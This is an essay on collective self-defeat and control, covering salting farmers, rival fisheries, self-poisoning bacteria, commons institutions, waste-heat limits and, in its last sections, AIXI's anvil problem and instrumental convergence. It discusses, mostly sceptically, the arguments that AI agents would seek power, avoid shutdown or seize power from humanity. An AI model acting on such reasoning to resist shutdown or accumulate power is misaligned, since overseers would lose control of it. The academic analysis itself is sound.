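Suppose twelve farmers irrigate land above the same salty groundwater. As long as they all water lightly, each harvests 10 a year forever, which is worth 100 to her at a discount factor of 0.9. Any of them can flood her fields for one season and harvest an extra 6. But the extra water brings the salt closer to the surface and reduces every farmer's later harvests, including her own, by 0.5 a year. All twelve know this, and each cares only about her own harvests.

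A farmer who floods loses 0.5 × 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 4.5 in later years but gains 6, for a net gain of 1.5. The other eleven lose 4.5 each, or 49.5 in total. The table shows her payoff by how many of the others flood.

| Other farmers who flood | She holds back | She floods |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 101.5 |
| 5 | 77.5 | 79 |
| 11 | 50.5 | 52 |

Each agent does better by flooding, whatever the others do, so all twelve flood and each ends up with 52 instead of 100. A single agent facing the same choice between 100 and 52 held back.

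Whether a farmer gains by flooding depends on how many farmers share the valley. Suppose there are n of them, and each flooding takes 6/n a year off every farmer's later harvests, so the total damage is always 6 a year. The farmer who floods then loses 54/n herself, which is less than the 6 she gains when n is more than 9. A sole owner would therefore never flood the valley, but if she left it to ten equally patient and well-informed heirs, they would all flood it.

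This is direct collective self-defeat in the strict sense. The farmers have true beliefs, make no errors and have no bad luck, but each achieves her goal less well than if none of them had followed her own interests. The three-line proof still holds for each farmer, because the acts open to her don't include the other eleven holding back. More foresight wouldn't help them, but if each wrongly believed that she would lose 7 rather than 4.5 by flooding, they would all hold back and get 100.

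Slightly different goals would also save the farmers. A farmer who gives her neighbours' losses just over 3 per cent of the weight she gives her own won't flood, because together they would lose 49.5. The weight needed never exceeds about 11 per cent, however many farmers there are. But these losses are easier to overlook in a large group. With a thousand farmers, each flooding takes only 0.006 a year from each of them, and Parfit thought that people wrongly ignore effects this small even when the total is large. His example is a commuter who saves himself some time by driving but delays a thousand others by two seconds each.

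### Rivals fishing the same stock

The damage in the valley is a fixed amount, but fish that one boat leaves in the sea can breed, and another boat can catch them. In *The Great Fish War*, Levhari and Mirman (1980) modelled two countries that fish the same stock, each taking the other's actions into account.

Let the stock be 1 when nobody fishes. If R is what remains after this year's fishing, next year's stock is R^a, where a is between 0 and 1. For example, if a is 0.5, a remainder of 0.25 grows to 0.5. Each country's utility is the logarithm of its catch, so doubling the catch always adds the same amount of utility, and catching nothing is infinitely bad.

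Each country catches a fixed share of the stock, so a stock that is 1 per cent larger means a catch about 1 per cent larger this year, a per cent larger next year, a² per cent the year after, and so on. After discounting, these gains add up to 1/(1 − aδ). A country that catches c therefore maximises

ln c + [aδ/(1 − aδ)] × ln R

The first term is the value of this year's catch, and the second is the value to that country of the fish left behind. Another tonne caught adds 1/c to the first term and takes [aδ/(1 − aδ)]/R off the second. The country does best when these are equal, which is when

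c = R × (1 − aδ)/(aδ)

With a at 0.5 and δ at 0.9, each country catches about 1.22 times what remains when everyone has finished. If n countries do this, the share of the stock they leave is

aδ/(n − (n − 1)aδ)

Cooperating countries behave like a single owner and leave aδ of the fish, or 45 per cent, while two rivals leave 29 per cent. Alderborn and Marín-Solano (2025), in *A Coalitional Great Fish War Model with Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting*, restate the game for any number of countries, and their equations give the same shares.

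The next table shows where the stock and the catches settle, as percentages of the unfished stock.

| Countries | Stock under rivalry | Each country's catch under rivalry | Each country's catch under cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 24.8 | 24.8 |
| 2 | 29 | 10.3 | 12.4 |
| 4 | 17 | 3.5 | 6.2 |
| 12 | 6.4 | 0.5 | 2.1 |

When twelve rivals fish the same stock, each ends up with about a quarter of what it could have had. They know exactly how the fish breed, and they all leave some for next year. But in deciding how many to leave, each counts only its own benefit and ignores the benefit to the other eleven.

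If one country shows more restraint than this, the others catch some of the fish it spares. In this example, each country catches 55 per cent of what the others leave. With two countries, each catches 35.5 of every 100 tonnes. If one cuts its catch to 27.5 tonnes, the other's best catch rises to 39.9 tonnes, so it takes more than half of the 8 tonnes that the first country spared.

Real rivals can do much worse than the countries in the model, which rests on two optimistic assumptions. A stock that fishing has cut to 1 per cent of its natural size recovers to 10 per cent within a year, and no country ever wants to take the last fish, because catching nothing the following year would be infinitely bad.

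### Agreements and threats

Cooperation would make all the countries better off, but each would do even better by leaving while the others kept cooperating. When twelve countries cooperate, each catches 4.6 of every 100 tonnes. If one leaves and the other eleven keep cooperating, the one that left catches 35.5 tonnes and the rest catch 3.2 each. Alderborn and Marín-Solano cite a proof by Kwon that, in the standard version of this game, no coalition of more than two countries is stable if all the countries choose their catches at the same time.

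They found that a coalition of all the countries can be stable if the countries are strongly biased towards the present, as the impatient farmer was. This doesn't necessarily help the fish much. A coalition whose members gave every later year only half weight would leave 29 per cent of the stock, no more than two unbiased rivals would. The evidence on how impatience affects real fishermen is mixed. Alderborn and Marín-Solano describe a study of Brazilian shrimp fishermen in which the impatient ones used more destructive gear, and one in Zanzibar in which the impatient ones exploited the fish less, perhaps because they invested less in equipment.

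Levhari and Mirman assume that each country responds to the size of the fish stock but not to how the other has behaved. Real countries can remember who broke an agreement and retaliate. *The Great Fish War: A Cooperative Solution* (1982), a Caltech working paper, therefore analyses the fishery as a repeated game in which credible threats might enforce cooperation.

A threat could keep the farmers in the valley from flooding their fields. Suppose they all promise to hold back, but say they will flood the year after anyone breaks the promise. A farmer who broke it would gain 1.5 from her own flooding but then lose 0.9 × 11 × 4.5, or about 44.6, when the others retaliated. She would end up with about 57 instead of 100, so she keeps the promise. The threat is easy to believe because flooding benefits each of the others anyway.

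Retaliation deters her only if the other farmers notice what she did, however. If they take 34 years or more to trace the salt to her, she discounts their retaliation so heavily that she does better by flooding. They might also prefer to forgive her. From the year after she floods, each of them can still expect 95 if they all continue to hold back, but only 51.5 if they all retaliate. If she expects them to agree to forgive her, she has little to fear. Cave (1987), in *Long-Term Competition in a Dynamic Game*, studied this problem in the fishing game by asking which agreements would survive renegotiation.

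Parfit doesn't count repeated cases of this kind as true dilemmas, because holding back may be better for the agent herself. He thinks a few nations or companies can often influence one another's choices. When there are very many people, though, one person's choice is unlikely to affect what most of the others do.

### Bacteria that poison themselves

A population of bacteria can do this sort of damage to itself without any foresight at all. Ratzke, Denk and Gore (2018), in *Ecological suicide in microbes*, grew a soil bacterium, a species of *Paenibacillus*, in a liquid containing 1 per cent glucose. As the bacteria multiplied, they released acids that lowered the pH from a neutral 7 to about 4. This species cannot survive in such acidic conditions, and after 24 hours the researchers found no viable cells. (Their test would have missed any that needed more than 48 hours to form a colony.)

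To check that the acid was responsible, the researchers added phosphate, a buffer that limits changes in pH. A little more buffer slowed the deaths, and a lot more prevented them. With a moderate amount, dense populations died out within a day, but sparse ones grew and survived. When they moved a hundredth of each moderately buffered culture into fresh liquid every day, the populations swung up and down, because a large population one day tended to leave a small one the next.

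The bacteria did better when conditions were worse for growth. With less glucose, they grew to lower densities, produced less acid and survived. They also survived with moderate doses of an antibiotic, alcohol or salt. These substances kill the bacteria at high doses, but moderate doses slowed their growth enough to keep the liquid habitable.

A fine could do the same for the farmers. If flooding carries a fine of 2, a farmer who floods loses 0.5 overall, so nobody floods. The fine makes flooding a worse option for each farmer, yet they all end up with 100 instead of 52. It also works better than the antibiotic, because nobody has to pay it. Better drainage would be the equivalent of the buffer, since it would let the valley absorb more water before the salt rose.

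To see how common this self-destruction is, Ratzke and colleagues examined 119 soil strains and tested the ones that changed the pH most. Of the 21 strains with reported results, five died out with little buffer but grew with more. Four grew more slowly with little buffer, eleven grew about equally well either way, and one grew better with less. Because the tested strains were chosen for changing the pH strongly, this doesn't mean that a quarter of all soil bacteria behave this way.

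Different species can also rescue or kill one another. Ratzke and Gore (2018), in *Modifying and reacting to the environmental pH can drive bacterial interactions*, studied two bacteria that harm themselves, one by making its surroundings too alkaline and the other by making them too acidic. In a sufficiently buffered liquid, the acid producer kept the alkali producer alive. But when they grew the alkali producer with a species that needs acid, the alkali producer killed both itself and the other species.

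It's puzzling that evolution hasn't eliminated such behaviour. Ratzke and colleagues suggest that a cell which uses glucose quickly has an advantage over slower neighbours, even if this kills the whole population. This would resemble the competition between strains in a shared host. But they say this is speculation, and their main experiment doesn't test it, because it involved a single strain with no slower rival. Denk mentions another possibility in LMU's *When toxins preserve populations* (2018), which is that changing the pH may help mixed communities of soil bacteria cope with sudden changes.

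Some bacteria avoid this. Ratzke and colleagues cite work on several species of *Burkholderia* whose cells release signalling molecules, which build up when the cells are crowded. Normal strains respond to the build-up by changing their metabolism, and they survive. Mutants that lack the signalling system die in much the same way as the *Paenibacillus*. The signal makes each cell's behaviour depend on how many others there are, without the cells understanding the danger or agreeing to avoid it.

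### Does collective self-defeat refute a theory?

Farmers, unlike bacteria, can ask whether they are reasoning well. Suppose the people in the next valley have the same land and choices, but none of them floods. They might tell the twelve farmers, "You think we're irrational, but we are better off than you, even by your own standards." Parfit imagines an exchange like this and defends those who follow their own interests. Each person in the next valley could have gained 1.5 by flooding, so each is doing worse for herself than she could. She is better off than the twelve farmers only because her neighbours also pass up that gain.

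The people in the next valley could reply that, although each of them does worse than she could, together they do better. Parfit accepts this but denies that it refutes the Self-interest Theory. He thinks the theory applies to everyone but is about what each person should do, not what they should all do together, so it does not imply that a group who followed it would do well. If the twelve farmers had to choose a code of conduct to teach in their schools, under the theory they should choose one that required restraint.

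Parfit takes a stricter view of morality, which he thinks is a code for everyone to follow together. Suppose each farmer wants the extra harvest for her children and thinks she has a special duty to them. If they all flood, all their children will be worse off, so the common belief in such duties is collectively self-defeating here. Parfit thinks we should revise it. Ideally, everyone would hold back. If some farmers won't, each of the others should still hold back as long as enough of them do so to be better off than if everyone had flooded.

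Two farmers in the valley are enough to gain by holding back together. They get 55 each if the other ten flood, compared with 52 if everyone floods. On the revised moral view, each of the two should hold back if she expects the other to. But she could get 56.5 by flooding while the other held back, so under the Self-interest Theory she should still flood.

Hammerton (2020), in *Agent-Relative Consequentialism and Collective Self-Defeat*, defends this revision against the complaint that it is just a patch. He gives Parfit's reason for it, which is that people go wrong when they judge acts one at a time and ignore the combined effects of sets of acts. He also notes that some critics think the revision is unnecessary because ordinary morality already has rules that prevent these cases. Budolfson (2024), in *Why Morality and Other Forms of Normativity are Sometimes Dramatically Directly Collectively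 Self-Defeating*, rejects Parfit's requirement and argues that even morality can be self-defeating in this way.

Some defenders of the Self-interest Theory object to the Instrumental Theory because an agent whose aims change can follow it and do worse over time, like the impatient farmer with her five springs. But Parfit points out that groups of people who follow the Self-interest Theory can also do worse. Its defenders can't easily treat self-defeat over time as a refutation while excusing self-defeat between people.

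Fullhart (2023), in *Embracing self-defeat in normative theory*, argues more broadly that philosophers treat self-defeat inconsistently. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two suspects each get a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, but both would do better if neither confessed. Most philosophers accept that following self-interest can be collectively self-defeating here. In other debates, such as whether it is rational to prefer a pleasure because it is nearer in time, philosophers often reject a theory just because it is self-defeating.

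Fullhart would remove the inconsistency by no longer counting self-defeat as a fault in any theory of what an agent ought to do overall. We can say without contradiction that each farmer should flood and that the twelve shouldn't all flood, because we are comparing different options. We take the others' behaviour as given when we judge one farmer's act, but not when we judge all twelve acts together. Fullhart thinks a farmer can decide what to do only from the judgment about her own act, since the other judgment leaves out her knowledge that she can't choose for everyone.

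To support this, he imagines 100,000 people living under a dictatorship that controls them with electric bracelets. The bracelets stop working for a few minutes, which leaves the people no time to talk. A revolt will succeed if everyone joins in, but if it fails, the government will torture and execute anyone who took off a bracelet. They would all do best to revolt together, but each would be foolish to try, because at least one of the others will surely lose his nerve.

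The valley is less clear-cut than this, because a farmer who holds back alone loses only 1.5 and saves her neighbours 49.5. That gives her a good moral reason to hold back, but it gives her an instrumental reason only if she cares about her neighbours. If she cares even a little, holding back is already instrumentally rational for her.

We could instead remove the inconsistency by treating self-defeat as a fault wherever it occurs. Instrumental rationality would then fail as a theory, but so would any theory that gives people different aims and so leads to such dilemmas, including the common belief that parents should put their own children first. That seems too much to give up because of what happens in the valley, so I think Parfit and Fullhart are right that the theory survives. But the farmers' case still supports the weaker criticism that skilled instrumental reasoners can ruin what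 they depend on, and better reasoning by each farmer wouldn't fix this.

### Missing institutions

One could also blame the valley's lack of rules rather than the farmers' reasoning. Parfit thinks such dilemmas are one of the main reasons we need politics as well as morality. A political solution makes the harmful choice impossible, or changes the rewards and penalties so that restraint is better for each person. The fine of 2 is such a solution, and every farmer has an instrumental reason to vote for it.

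But someone has to pay for enforcement, and each farmer would like the others to pay. Suppose an inspector costs each of the twelve 1 a year, so holding back is worth 90 to each instead of 100. They could agree to start the scheme only if all twelve sign. A farmer who refuses then gets 52, and one who signs gets 90 if the others sign too, so signing is in her interest. She might still hold out for a discount, since the scheme can't start without her.

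The political scientist Elinor Ostrom collected evidence that people do set up such schemes. The ecologist Garrett Hardin had argued in *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968) that herders sharing an open pasture would ruin it, and many readers concluded that only private ownership or state control could prevent this. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Ostrom described communities that had managed shared pastures, forests and irrigation systems by their own rules, in some cases for centuries.

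In the Swiss village of Törbel, under a rule dating from 1517, no villager could send more cows to the shared summer pasture than he could feed through the winter. The rule was easy to check because neighbours could count a villager's cows and see his hay. An official could fine anyone who broke it and keep half the fine, so he had a personal reason to look for violators.

Some of the schemes Ostrom described were less secure. At Alanya in Turkey, fishermen drew lots for places to fish and moved along the coast by one place each day, so that everyone had a turn at the best spots. Each man made sure nobody took his place when his turn came. The scheme mainly prevented fights over places and did less to limit the total catch. Ostrom counted it as working but fragile. She counted Bodrum, also in Turkey, as a failure. Newcomers kept arriving, the boats became too numerous for the fish, and the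 fishermen never agreed on workable rules.

She concluded that lasting schemes tended to have clear limits on who could use the resource, rules that suited local conditions, a say for users in changing those rules, and penalties that started small and rose for repeat offenders. The users, or people answerable to them, monitored compliance. Most users followed the rules as long as most others did too, so monitoring also reassured them that they weren't being exploited.

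Since Ostrom looked for schemes that had lasted, her cases can't show how often people succeed. But in 2010, Michael Cox and two colleagues reviewed 91 later studies and found her principles well supported. Ostrom, James Walker and Roy Gardner also ran laboratory experiments in which people drew on a shared resource for real money. Players who couldn't communicate overused it badly. Letting them talk helped a lot, even though nobody could enforce their agreements, and groups that chose their own system of fines did better still.

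The effect of talk alone suggests that the players didn't care only about money. If they had, each would have promised to hold back and then broken the promise. Many of them presumably cared about keeping their word or being fair, so restraint was a good means to what they wanted. This supports the view that people can escape these dilemmas without giving up instrumental reasoning, but it also means that rules may work partly because most people aren't as selfish as the twelve farmers.

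Ostrom's principles are easiest to apply where the users are few, know one another and can see who is doing the damage. A rule required Indian cotton farmers to plant refuges, but little stopped them from ignoring it. Nations sharing an ocean or the atmosphere have no government above them to enforce a fine. They can still reach agreements, as they did to protect the ozone layer. But that treaty needed the main producers of ozone-depleting gases to join, and it restricted trade in those gases with countries that stayed out.

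## Which rational agents the arguments reach

The nations that joined the ozone treaty had no other atmosphere to move to. One of the twelve farmers, by contrast, could flood her fields, sell up before the salt rose and leave the buyer to find out. Whether control that ruins an environment also defeats the controller depends on facts like these about the agent, as well as on how well it reasons. Control defeats an agent's goals by harming the agent when five conditions hold together:

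1. Dependence: the agent needs something in its environment in order to survive, stay healthy or act.
2. Damage: its control damages that thing.
3. Timing: the damage comes while the agent's goals still need the thing, and sets them back by more than the control gained.
4. No exit: the agent can't leave, or replace what it has damaged.
5. No restraint: the agent fails to foresee the damage, or foresees it and still doesn't hold back.

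None of the critics sets out these conditions together. They are drawn from the points where each critic's argument failed, and each condition excludes cases that can look like self-defeat. For example, the directors of the irrigation company don't depend on the fields, and the Cuban planters made their fortunes before the soil washed away. A patient farmer who knows about the salt will water lightly, while an impatient one will water heavily but gain more than she loses by her own weighting, so she doesn't meet the timing condition.

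Few agents go ahead when they see that the damage will outweigh the gain. Those who do include agents who share an environment with rivals and agents whose weights shift as a date approaches. Self-defeat can be strict only for agents who go ahead knowingly, because the others who meet all five conditions have missed or misjudged the damage.

### Four agents

An industrial society comes closest to meeting all five. It needs fertile soil and a tolerable climate, its industry damages both, and it can't leave. Timing is harder to judge, because a society has no single goal and much of the damage will fall on people who aren't yet born. People today who want their grandchildren to live well still need the soil to achieve that goal, but many of those who care only about their own lifetimes will achieve their goals before they die. Scientists foresee much of the damage, but rivalry keeps companies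 and governments from using that knowledge to restrain themselves.

Suppose a machine's only goal is to empty a flooded mine by noon tomorrow. It cools its motor with water from the mine, so pumping removes the water the motor needs. At noon the mine is dry, and at one o'clock the motor burns out. The machine has destroyed itself by achieving its goal, so this is not goal defeat. If its goal had been to keep the mine dry for ten years, the same pumping would have defeated that goal.

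An agent that can move on is in a different position, but its exit has to be cheap and quick. Take the earlier choice between restraint, worth 100 at a discount factor of 0.9, and control that yields 16 this season and 4 a season afterwards. Suppose the farmer can move to a fresh field next season at a cost of m, and will treat that field gently. Using up the first field is then worth

16 + 0.9 × (100 − m) = 106 − 0.9m

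This is more than 100 as long as moving costs less than about 6.7. If moving is free but she must first spend one season on the salted field, her total is 100.6. If she must spend two seasons, it falls to 95.7, and she would have done better to hold back. A farmer with an endless supply of fresh fields and a moving cost of 2 does best by ruining one every season. A farmer who knows she has reached her last field spares it.

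An agent that can rebuild what it uses also avoids defeating itself. If drains costing 4 a season carry off the salt, heavy watering brings in 12 a season after costs, or 120 in total, against 100 for restraint. The drains are worth paying for at any price below 6 a season. However, they need pumps and fuel, and the salty water has to go into somebody's river, so the farmer depends less on the soil's natural drainage but more on these other things.

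### Waste heat

One could go on replacing things in this way, so it's worth asking whether an agent could ever stop depending on its environment altogether. Physics suggests that it couldn't. Whenever an agent turns energy into useful work, some of the energy becomes waste heat, and an engine that runs on heat can never convert all of it. The most it can convert is

η = 1 − T_C/T_H

Here η is the engine's efficiency, and T_H and T_C are the temperatures of its hot side and its surroundings in kelvins. Every agent that acts therefore needs somewhere to release its heat.

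Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, estimated how long a technological species could keep increasing its energy use before the heat made its planet uninhabitable. They assumed that energy use grows at a constant percentage each year and that practically all of the energy ends up as waste heat. They also held the planet's sunlight and reflectivity constant. The heat then raises the surface temperature until the planet radiates away as much energy as it receives. Since radiation rises with the fourth power of temperature, the warming is

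ΔT/T₀ = (1 + 4Q/((1 − A)S))^¼ − 1

T₀ is the temperature without the waste heat, about 288 kelvins for Earth. Q is the waste heat per square metre. S is the sunlight reaching the top of the atmosphere, 1,360 watts per square metre for Earth, and A is the fraction of that sunlight the planet reflects, about 0.3.

Humanity used about 180,000 terawatt-hours of energy in 2022, which gives a Q of 0.04 watts. By comparison, human-emitted greenhouse gases trap about 2.7 watts. But Q would eventually become large if energy use kept growing steadily. The next table applies the formula to two amounts of warming, starting from today's 0.04 watts. According to some ecological models, a rapid warming of 6 degrees might be enough to collapse the diversity of life. At 42 degrees, the planet could start losing its water.

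| Yearly growth in energy use | Years to 6 degrees of warming | Years to 42 degrees of warming |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 620 | about 840 |
| 2% | about 310 | about 420 |

Balbi and Lingam conclude that a planet whose energy use grows by roughly 1 per cent a year would probably become uninhabitable within about 1,000 years of the start of rapid growth, which for humanity was about 1800. Even if greater efficiency cut waste heat to a tenth, it would delay this by only about 230 years, because energy use growing at 1 per cent a year increases tenfold in that time.

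Solar power adds less heat because most of the sunlight it collects would have warmed the planet anyway. The extra heat comes from dark panels absorbing light that the ground would have reflected. Perfectly black panels would add 0.3 watts of heat for every watt they collected. If they covered the whole Earth, they would warm it by about 27 degrees, according to the formula. Growth in solar power would then have to stop, since there would be no more sunlight to collect. Balbi and Lingam leave open whether wind, water and tides, which may add no direct heat, could supply such growth.

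The model is deliberately simple. For the heat that industrial regions might release in 2100, it gave a warming of 0.36 degrees, somewhat below the 0.44 to 0.54 degrees of a detailed climate simulation. Its thresholds also concern life that needs liquid water, and a machine might tolerate much more heat. But even a machine would get less work from a heat engine in hotter surroundings. An engine with a hot side at 600 kelvins can convert at most 52 per cent of its heat into work when its surroundings are at 288 kelvins, and 45 per cent when they are at 330.

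So every agent that does physical work meets the dependence condition, at least for heat, but not every agent meets the damage condition, because the catastrophe in this model comes from growth in energy use. If humanity kept its energy use at the present level forever, the waste heat would warm the Earth by about a hundredth of a degree. Balbi and Lingam say that a technological species could level off or even reduce its energy use. It might also block some sunlight with particles in the air or shades in space, although that would leave less light for solar panels.

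Another reply is that the species could leave, or move its most energy-hungry industry to space or lifeless planets, where the heat would harm nobody. Balbi and Lingam take this seriously but point out that the more ambitious versions would be slow. They cite estimates of up to 100,000 years to make another planet fully habitable with present abilities, and about as long to reach a neighbouring star with chemical rockets, while the damage takes about 1,000 years. This is the farmer's problem of the slow exit on a larger scale, although moving factories into orbit needn't take nearly as long as moving a population.

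Leaving doesn't solve the problem of endless growth either. If energy use grows by 1 per cent a year, a second Earth's worth of surface for shedding heat allows only 70 more years of growth. An agent that insists on growing for ever will eventually run short of places to put its heat, wherever it goes. But hardly any goal requires endless growth in energy use, and an agent with a more modest goal can stop growing.

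### An agent that leaves itself out

Someone who pumps heat into the air can at least work out that the air will get warmer. AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal agent by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, has a stranger failure of foresight. It has no physical form, and no computer could calculate its choices exactly. Researchers use it as a standard for perfect learning and planning.

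At each step, AIXI takes an action and receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward. It doesn't know what sort of world it is in, so it considers every computer program that could be turning its actions into its percepts. It gives shorter programs more weight, because it treats simpler explanations as more probable. Apart from a constant factor, the probability it gives to a series of percepts e after a series of actions a is

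ξ(e | a) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), with the sum taken over every program p that turns a into e

Here ℓ(p) is the length of the program in bits, so a 10-bit program gets eight times the weight of a 13-bit one. AIXI drops the programs its experience has ruled out and chooses the action with the highest expected total reward.

In this formula, the actions come from outside the world that the programs describe. Wyeth and Hutter's *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) therefore calls AIXI a "Cartesian dualist" and compares it to someone playing a video game. The player watches the screen and presses the buttons, but nothing in the game can damage his brain.

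Now suppose that engineers build a robot that approximates AIXI, with its computer inside its head. According to *Anvil Problem*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky predicted that such an agent would at some point drop an anvil on its own head to see what happens. It might give a weight of 1 per cent to the hypothesis that this would bring rewards worth 300, and otherwise expect its rewards to carry on as before, worth 100. Dropping the anvil then has an expected value of

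0.01 × 300 + 0.99 × 100 = 102

This is more than the 100 AIXI expects from leaving the anvil alone, so it drops the anvil. An agent that realised the anvil would smash its computer unless the odd hypothesis were true would have used 0 in place of AIXI's second 100, and got a total of 3 for dropping it.

The robot could learn a great deal about anvils, metal and computers and still never consider that it might stop choosing actions. All its hypotheses are about which percepts will follow its actions, and in all of them it goes on choosing the best action at every later step.

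The obvious repair is to train AIXI with rewards and punishments. In Bensinger's *The Problem with AIXI* (2014), an imaginary defender of AIXI called Xia proposes punishing the robot a little more with each step it takes towards a cliff, so that it learns to stay away. Bensinger replies that the robot will learn only what its trainers consider dangerous, and may ignore a threat that they would overlook. It may also suspect that a reward at the bottom of the cliff is large enough to justify a few small punishments. And it may notice that punishments come only when someone's hand is near the button, and try the cliff again when nobody is there.

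Xia also suggests letting the robot experience harmless changes to its hardware, such as a magnet that slows its arm, until it learns how its body works. This seems more promising to me than Bensinger allows, though he is right that it won't help much if the robot's tampering makes it forget what it did. *Anvil Problem* notes a related argument that carefully redefining how AIXI acts after it departs from its own policy may solve the problem in practice. On this argument, an agent that works out what it would have chosen, and finds that its body did something else, can learn that physical events interfere with its actions. It could then avoid an anvil as a likely cause of permanent interference, even if it never believed that its mind was physical.

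Researchers have also tried putting the agent inside the world it models. Wyeth and Hutter studied a version that looks for a single set of rules behind both its actions and its percepts. They proved that if an adversary picks the actions, this agent can fail to learn even a world in which each percept copies the last action. But the agent may never choose such actions itself, and a standard adjustment to its probabilities lets it learn any deterministic world. They rate reflective AIXI more highly because it can consider worlds that contain agents as complex as itself. It still needs unlimited computing power, which no physical agent has.

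The original AIXI can't consider such worlds. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains that AIXI is not one of the programs on its own list. If its environment contains a second AIXI, the true description of that environment is also missing from the list, so mathematical guarantees that assume the list includes the true description no longer apply.

### Plumwood's masters and AIXI

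AIXI is a little like Plumwood's masters of the world, who overlook the ecosystems that keep them alive. Its model of the world omits the computer it runs on. In both cases, a detailed picture of the world may leave out the fact that its holder is part of that world. Plumwood was writing about people and cultures, however, so this comparison goes beyond her claims.

The comparison is imperfect because her masters can find out that they are wrong. Their culture taught them the bad habit of feeling independent of nature, but if the harvest fails, they get hungry and can come to believe that they need the soil. AIXI can't hold the corresponding belief about its hardware because its list of possible worlds includes none in which that belief is true.

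*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) describes another weakness of AIXI, one that people share more plainly. AIXI eventually learns to predict the rewards of the actions it takes, but generally not of those it never takes. A farmer who has always watered heavily may likewise know exactly what heavy watering yields, but not how she would have done with less. Experience of controlling its environment doesn't by itself teach an agent how it would do with less control.

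The anvil case complicates the three-line proof that a maximiser can't expect to do worse than it would by holding back. The proof still holds, because dropping the anvil is AIXI's best option by its own estimates. Those estimates are false, so this isn't self-defeat in Parfit's strict sense. But unlike mistaking petrol for gin, which anyone can do, AIXI's mistake follows from the definition that was supposed to make it ideal. If AIXI were the correct account of instrumental rationality, a critic could fairly say that a perfectly instrumentally rational agent with a physical body may destroy itself.

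The better conclusion is that AIXI is the wrong account for agents with bodies. The general formula for expected utility allows an agent to count its own destruction among the outcomes. Broome's man on the windowsill, for example, knew that he would die. *Embedded Agency* (2019) argues that the current best theories of rational agency make "dualistic" assumptions like AIXI's, and this may well be true of how theorists usually set up their problems. But that would be a gap in the theories, since people don't need a better theory to avoid destroying themselves.

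A weaker form of the worry applies to every physical agent. An agent that is part of its environment is smaller than the whole, so it can't contain a complete model of that environment, including itself. Bateson's television screen had the same limitation. But an incomplete model can include the facts that matter for survival, such as that salt kills wheat and that anvils break computers. So the failure of foresight in the list of conditions is common but not universal.

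### If power helps with almost any goal

The five conditions may seem to conflict with instrumental convergence, the well-known claim that survival and resources are useful to rational agents with almost any final goal. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that agents with very different goals would have reasons to pursue some of the same things, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its best-known statement in 2012. Later writers group survival, resources and similar things together as power. If power helps with nearly everything, it is puzzling that agents could defeat themselves by gaining more control.

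The claim is more limited than it sounds. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, makes it precise by defining a lottery as a set of probabilities for the possible final outcomes, and an agent's power in a situation as the range of lotteries it can bring about through its choice of strategy. He then asks what an agent would choose if we knew only that it had goals, so that it was as likely to prize any one outcome as any other.

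Suppose that one situation offers every lottery that another does, and some more. Tarsney proves that such an agent is more likely than not to choose the situation with more lotteries, though it isn't certain to, because the extra lotteries may be no use to it. If the larger range of lotteries extends beyond the smaller one in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose the larger range, because it can get a little more of whatever it wants there. Survival fits this pattern because a dead agent has only one lottery left, which a living agent could usually get by doing nothing.

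But most choices open some possibilities and close others, and Tarsney also proves that no measure of power can rank all such choices in a way that predicts what an agent with unknown goals will choose. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In one situation, an agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving a one in three chance of each of the others. In another, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to a half, leaving a one in six chance of each of the others. An agent that dreads one outcome and is equally happy with the rest should choose the first situation, where it is sure to avoid the outcome it dreads. An agent that wants one outcome and is indifferent among the rest should choose the second, where its chance of getting that outcome is a half instead of a third. Which situation gives the agent more power therefore depends on its goals.

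Tarsney concludes that the claim has some truth in it but may have little predictive value, except where an agent has a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Most agents would find such power attractive, whatever their goals. The claim would be much less useful for predicting what agents do in a world where many of them compete and seeking power is risky and means giving up a quiet life.

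Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, raises a different objection, that Bostrom's statement moves from what would help agents achieve their goals to what they are likely to pursue. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. The argument that AI systems will seize power from humanity needs the even stronger claim that many agents would pursue power to a catastrophic degree. He thinks the leading arguments fail to establish this.

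One of those arguments is a theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues, which shows that in a certain sense most goals favour keeping options open. Being shut down leaves no options, so most goals favour avoiding it. Thorstad responds by imagining a place called Dreamland, which an agent can never leave but where it can move forever among many harmless states, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most goals favour going there. This seems absurd, since a sensible agent would see that these states are much alike. If the number of states doesn't matter in Dreamland, it is unclear why it should help us predict whether an agent would avoid being shut down.

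### Control and power

A farmer who salts her field exercises a great deal of control and ends up with less power. She can choose any harvest from 0 to 16 sacks of wheat next season if the field is sound, but only from 0 to 4 if it is salted. The sound field gives her every option the salted one does and many more, so as far as wheat goes, she has lost power in the simplest of Tarsney's senses.

Her extra 6 sacks from this season complicate the comparison, because she might sell them and buy a passage abroad that she couldn't otherwise afford. Each situation then offers options that the other lacks, so we can't say which gives her more power without knowing what she wants. If she wants wheat, with the same weights as before, the sound field gives her more power. It is worth 100 to her at the start of next season, while the salted field is worth 40 and she has only 6 extra sacks to offset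 the loss.

If power means the ability to achieve one's goals, control that harms the controller and defeats its goals reduces its power, even if the control is working perfectly. The critics of mastery are right that people often confuse control with power. A ministry may count dams and a landowner may count irrigated acres, and both totals can rise while the ministry and the landowner become less able to achieve their goals. But this is not an objection to the claim that power is useful, because an agent that understood the claim and knew that irrigation was building up salt in the soil would have a reason to protect the field.

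The philosopher Dmitri Gallow complained that some definitions of power make its usefulness a tautology. If power is by definition the ability to pursue one's ends effectively and without cost, nobody could doubt that it helps. Tarsney replies that his own results are simple but not empty, because they show, for example, that an agent may accept a risk to gain power. That seems fair, but Gallow's complaint does apply to anyone who answers the environmental critics by calling every harmful kind of control "not really power". The interesting claim is that agents with many different goals will do well to get more water, land or machinery. Tarsney himself thinks that the case for resources depends on a good deal of idealisation, and the salted field shows one way it can fail.

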